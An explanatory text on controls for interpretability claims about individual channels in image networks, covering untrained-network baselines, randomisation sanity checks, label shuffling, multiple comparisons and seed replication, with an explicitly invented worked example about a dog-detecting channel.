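An artefact is a result that looks like the effect a researcher wants to find but comes from the network's design, the choice of images or chance. A channel's apparent meaning can be an artefact even if the channel outperforms every other direction in its layer. To rule this out, researchers repeat the measurement under conditions where only an artefact could produce the result.

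### Selective neurons in untrained networks

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, tested 100 untrained copies of AlexNet with random weights. They showed the networks faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 neurons responded significantly more to faces than to other images (p < 0.001). Chance would produce no more than about 43 at that threshold. These neurons also responded more strongly to faces than to other images when tested with faces that hadn't been used to find them, and images optimised to activate them looked like faces. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, found such neurons after shuffling a trained AlexNet's weights, which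 keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement.

Some channels in an untrained network can respond more strongly to faces than to other images, because random filters in several layers respond to many arrangements of light and dark, and a few of those resemble a face. To claim that training produced face channels, a researcher has to show that the trained network has more or better face channels than untrained copies do.

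The study also examines individual neurons rather than whole channels. The layer has 256 channels with 169 positions each, so 250 neurons is about one position per channel on average. Baek and colleagues found that no particular filter produced most of the face-selective neurons, and that neurons with the same filter differed in selectivity. A channel that encoded faces should respond to them wherever they appear, so testing several positions would rule out most channels in which only some neurons are selective.

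Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, challenged Nasr and colleagues' finding of number-selective neurons in a network trained to recognise objects. Nasr and colleagues had shown the network 336 images of dots and classed 9.6% of the 37,632 neurons in its last convolutional layer as number-selective. Using the same images, Zhang and Wu found that 12.8% were number-selective in an untrained copy. As they added images, the share in the trained network fell to about 2% and then to zero.

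Zhang and Wu blame the small number of images, but false positives alone can't explain the result. A neuron counted as number-selective if its response varied with the number of dots (p < 0.01) but did not differ significantly between three sets of images, which varied the dots' size, density and shape in different ways. By chance, only about 1% of neurons would meet the first condition, however many images were used. More probably, many neurons responded to something that usually increases with number, such as total area, and failed the second condition only when there were more than 336 images, enough to reveal the differences between the sets. That condition becomes very strict in large samples, because even a tiny difference can disqualify a neuron. Still, in a network that Zhang and Wu trained to count dots, about 60% of neurons met both conditions with the largest sample.

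Selective neurons can also behave differently in trained and untrained networks. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that number-selective neurons in an untrained network mostly preferred the smallest or largest numbers, and that their responses varied more than those in the trained network. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* (2023) used ablation to show that number neurons present before training were not critical afterwards. A trained network may therefore contain selective neurons left over from its random initial weights but rely on others.

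### Randomising the layers above a channel

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether attribution heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. In another, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A method that explains what a normally trained network has learned should give different heatmaps for these networks.

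Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, produced nearly the same heatmaps after the weights were randomised. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the network.

The results for integrated gradients matter most here, because researchers also use that method to score channels. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the method's heatmap, but the signs of the scores were no longer related to the original ones. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which hadn't changed.

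Channel attribution treats the channel's activation as the input, so very active channels can keep large scores even when the layers above them are random. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for normally distributed random weights with a mean of zero. For example, if one channel is ten times as active as another, its contribution to a unit in the next layer will be larger in absolute value about 94% of the time.

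To test whether similar images share important channels because of their meaning, a researcher can randomise every layer above those channels, recompute the importance scores and count the overlap again. If two bedroom images still share as many top-scoring channels, the overlap comes from their activations and doesn't depend on how the trained network uses those channels.

Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check but object to using it to rank attribution methods. Random noise would score very well because it never resembles the original heatmap. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers, randomising one layer can leave the logits much the same, in which case a correct explanation should also change little. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed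 when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label.

Untrained networks also provide a better baseline than guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict whether film reviews were positive from each layer of BERT, a language model. The classifiers did much better than guessing on every layer, but not significantly better than they did on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The input already contains much of the information, and random layers preserve some of it. Similarly, an untrained image network might separate beds from beaches by colour.

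The test compares the real result with the results from B untrained networks:

p = (1 + number of untrained results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 20 untrained networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Some measures are too insensitive to reveal much difference between trained and random models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders can get similar automatic labelling scores on trained and random language models. *SAEBench* (2025) found clearer differences with measures that use known labels. For instance, simple classifiers were right 94% of the time with the trained model's activations and 84% with the random model's.

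### Colour, texture and other visual cues

To test whether a channel responds to an object or to its appearance, researchers can keep the object and change everything else, or destroy the object and keep its colours and textures. Baek and colleagues used the second method on an untrained network. They cut faces into small patches and rearranged them, and also used "texforms", which keep the texture of a face but not its overall layout. The network's face-selective neurons responded much less to both than to intact faces, and no more than to other objects, so they were responding to the arrangement of the whole face. Because neurons in an untrained network can pass this test, passing it doesn't show that training produced the response. Researchers also need to compare the trained network with an untrained one.

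The studies of number tried to keep the number of items the same while changing other properties of the image. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* that density and area usually vary with number. One of the three image sets therefore kept the total area and density of the dots the same for every number, and another used different shapes spread over an equal area.

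These precautions don't guarantee that a network will cope with other changes. The network that Zhang and Wu trained to count was right 95.6% of the time on new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to 64.2% when they increased the variation in dot size by 50%. Yet 68.4% of its neurons had qualified as number-selective, with no significant difference between the image sets. An altered-image test therefore covers only the changes it includes, so a test with only wooden beds can't show how a channel responds to metal ones.

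To test whether a unit responds to texture or shape, researchers can use style transfer, which changes a photograph's textures but mostly keeps its outlines. Bau and colleagues used a method of this kind on units in their scene classifier. To test the effect of a background, researchers can cut a dog out of a photograph taken on a lawn and paste it onto a beach. Pasting also creates an unnatural outline, so they should paste some dogs onto other lawns too. If activation falls equally in both cases, the pasting caused the drop rather than the change of background.

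### Labels that depend on the image collection

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection twice on the same scene classifier, using two parts of the Broden collection. Of the 123 channels they labelled, 60 received very different labels from the two parts. These are five of their examples:

| Channel | Label from ADE20k (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
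|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (8.2%) | Potted plant (19.4%) |
| 435 | Runway (7.1%) | Airplane (18.9%) |
| 185 | Chair (7.7%) | Horse (15.3%) |
| 239 | Pool table (6.9%) | Horse (17.1%) |
| 446 | Pool table (19.3%) | TV (8.6%) |

The two labels for channel 9 nearly agree. Runways and airplanes often appear together, so channel 435 could respond to either. The last three channels are harder to explain. Channels 185 and 239 might respond to legs, which chairs, pool tables and horses all have, but a researcher would have to test this.

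Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels differ between datasets because the datasets contain different things. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's photographs but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. The method gives a channel the best label available, so a dataset with few horses will rarely produce the label "horse".

A channel might also respond to both horses and pool tables. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the differences, because a label from one collection usually had an IoU below 4% in the other. But the IoU is low for a very rare object even if the channel responds to every example of it. A better check is to measure the label's hit and false alarm rates in the other collection, because rarity doesn't limit either rate.

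*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tests labels by drawing many random samples from one image collection and labelling the neuron again on each. It then reports a set of likely labels instead of a single one. In ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's. Resampling shows whether a label depends on a few photographs, but if the collection has no horses, the researcher needs a second collection to test whether the neuron responds to them.

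Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend testing with images similar to the network's training data. This is a sensible way to find out how a channel behaves in normal use. But if beds and white linen always appear together in the training data, they will also appear together in similar images, which therefore can't show which of the two the channel responds to.

### The best of 934,400 comparisons

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the brain whose activity seemed to predict the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so a few passed by chance.

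Labelling channels carries the same risk. Comparing 512 channels with 1,825 concepts means testing 934,400 pairs. If no channel were related to any concept, about 934 pairs would still pass a test with a false positive rate of one in a thousand.

Rare concepts worsen the problem of chance matches. Suppose each concept appears in only two of 1,000 photographs, and a researcher looks at the ten photographs that activate each channel most. For a meaningless channel, the chance that both photographs of a given concept are among those ten is 10/1,000 × 9/999, or about 0.00009. Across 934,400 pairs of channels and concepts, the researcher would expect to find about 84 such matches, and could publish them, even if every channel were meaningless.

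The simplest control for chance matches is to choose a unit's label on one set of photographs and test it on another, because a chance match is unlikely to recur on new photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate images for the two steps. Bau and colleagues used photographs that the network hadn't seen in training, but they chose each label and calculated its IoU on the same photographs. This probably makes the scores slightly too high, although the airplane unit also did well on ImageNet.

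Shuffling the labels shows how many matches to expect by chance. The researcher gives each photograph the complete set of masks from another photograph, chosen at random, and repeats the entire search. Suppose 150 channels have an IoU above 4% with the real masks, and an average of 6 do with shuffled ones. Then about 6 of the 150 matches are probably due to chance. To test the best match in the layer, the researcher compares its IoU with the highest IoU between any channel and any concept in each shuffle.

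Moving the masks as a set is important because sky is usually at the top of a photograph, and its mask stays there after shuffling. A channel that responds to the top of every photograph will therefore match "sky" about as well with the shuffled masks as with the original ones, which shows that it isn't responding to sky. Shuffling won't reveal that a channel labelled "bed" responds to linen, because linen often appears with beds and so the match isn't due to chance.

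### One lucky network

Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. A channel found in one trained network might not appear in a network trained with a different seed.

A researcher can show that a particular medical classifier has a channel for rulers by studying that classifier alone, but has to train several to show that classifiers of this kind develop such channels. For the broader claim, the sample size is the number of networks, so testing more photographs or channels in one network doesn't increase it.

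Channel 150 in one network has no special connection with channel 150 in another, so the researcher has to repeat the whole search in each network. If the search succeeds in all five networks tested, the true success rate could still be as low as 55% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Success in ten out of ten raises this limit to 74%.

Untrained networks also vary in how many face-selective neurons they have. In those that Baek and colleagues tested, the mean was 250 and the standard deviation was 63. A trained network with 310 would therefore not be unusual compared with untrained ones, but comparing it with a single untrained network that had 190 could suggest that training had added 120. Few studies of single channels in classifiers report this kind of replication across networks. Bau and colleagues did find airplane units in both GoogLeNet and VGG-16, which suggests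 that such units don't depend on a particular random seed.

### Hypotheses that can fail

Controls are useful only if the researcher has said what result would count against the claim. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos argue that studies of heatmaps and single units have relied too much on intuition. Attractive images make this worse, because they can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not they reflect what the network does. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to question that feeling.

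They illustrate the alternative by improving a hypothesis in stages. The first version, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", can't be tested because "foundation" is undefined. The second, "If feature selectivity is important, we should find feature-selective neurons", can be tested, but such neurons might exist without being important. The third predicts that removing these neurons will reduce accuracy. The strongest predicts that removing curve-selective neurons will reduce accuracy on images with curves, in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on combinations of neurons, in which case removing a curve-selective combination should reduce accuracy more.

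The rival explanation is the most valuable part because it makes the experiment informative whatever the result. The proportionality requirement is more doubtful. Hayne and colleagues found that a highly selective unit with little activity may have almost no effect, so the prediction could fail even if the network depended on its active curve neurons.

Requiring a strict hypothesis at the start of a project would also prevent useful discoveries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations for this reason. Researchers can browse channels freely, provided they then test any claim about a channel in a way that could show it to be false.

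### An invented case: dogs on grass

In this invented example, a researcher studies the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier and scores ten photographs of dogs on grass for the class "park". One channel is among the top 20 channels for all ten photographs. It might respond to dogs, fur or grass, or it might be active on almost every photograph. The researcher writes down what each hypothesis predicts and excludes the ten photographs from all later tests because they were used to choose the channel.

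The first test uses 1,000 random photographs, also scored for "park". If the channel is generally active, it should be in the top 20 for most of them, but it is there for only 6%, so that hypothesis is very unlikely.

For the second test, the researcher sets a threshold that the channel exceeds on 5% of random photographs without dogs. The researcher then collects 200 new photographs of each of five kinds and counts how many exceed it:

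| Photographs | If dog | If fur | If grass | If generally active | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furry dogs on grass | High | High | High | About 5% | 84% |
| Furry dogs on sand or tiles | High | High | About 5% | About 5% | 78% |
| Empty lawns | About 5% | About 5% | High | About 5% | 9% |
| Fur rugs and coats | About 5% | High | About 5% | About 5% | 24% |
| Hairless dogs on tiles | High | About 5% | About 5% | About 5% | 62% |

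The first row repeats the original observation and fits three of the four hypotheses. The second and third rows count against grass, since removing it makes little difference and grass alone has little effect. The last two rows favour dogs over fur, because a dog without fur raises the rate from 5% to 62%, while fur without a dog raises it only to 24%. With 200 photographs of each kind, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points at most, so this difference isn't due to chance.

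The researcher doesn't need to correct for having 512 channels to choose from, because this test used new photographs and only one channel. The researcher would have needed a correction if they had searched all 512 for the best result in the table.

Third, the researcher tests the channel on a different image collection with the same threshold. Its activation exceeds the threshold for 73% of dog photographs and 6% of other photographs, so the label doesn't depend on the first collection.

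Fourth, the researcher repeats the procedure on 20 untrained networks, including choosing a channel using ten photographs. In the trained network, the rate for hairless dogs is 38 points higher than for fur. The largest difference in any untrained network is 11 points, which gives a p-value of 1/21. Training therefore probably produced the preference for dogs over fur.

The fifth test removes the channel by replacing its activation with a typical value. The "park" logit falls by 0.9 on average for parks with furry dogs, 0.7 for parks with hairless dogs and 0.1 for parks without dogs. Removing other channels that are about as active lowers the logit by 0.2 in all three cases. The network therefore uses the channel's response to dogs to recognise parks.

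Finally, the researcher repeats the search in ten networks trained with different seeds and finds a channel that passes the same tests in seven of them. In the original network, a direction fitted to dogs in separate photographs detects 93% of furry dogs on sand or tiles, while the channel detects 78% at the same false alarm rate.

These results favour the dog hypothesis. The researcher could write that this channel responds mainly to dogs and slightly to fur, and that the network uses it as evidence for parks. It would be wrong to call it *the* network's dog channel, because the fitted direction detects more dogs than the channel does. It would also be wrong to say that all such classifiers have a dog channel. The researcher should report that the channel might respond to four-legged animals in general, since none of the photographs showed a cat or a sheep.

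### Matching the control to the claim

Few claims need all of these tests. The table gives the least that each claim requires, using beds as the example:

| Claim | Minimum test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The channel affected this output on this photograph | Remove the channel and measure the change in the output | Other channels that are about as active |
| Bedrooms share important channels because of what they show | Compare pairs in which appearance and meaning vary separately | Random pairs scored for the same output |
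| The channel responds more to beds than to other things | Compare its responses on photographs not used to choose the label | Shuffled labels and a second image collection |
| The channel is a bed detector | Measure hit and false alarm rates on a representative sample | A threshold chosen on other photographs |
| The channel responds to beds themselves | Show beds without their usual colours, textures and surroundings, and the reverse | The same alterations to photographs of other objects |
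| Training produced the response | Run the full analysis on the trained network | The same analysis on several untrained networks |
| The network uses the channel as information about beds | Remove the channel and compare photographs in which beds and linen appear separately | Other channels that are about as active |
| The single channel is the right place to look | Compare it with a direction fitted to beds | Separate photographs for fitting and testing |
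| Networks of this kind develop a bed channel | Repeat the search in networks trained with different seeds | The same search in untrained networks |
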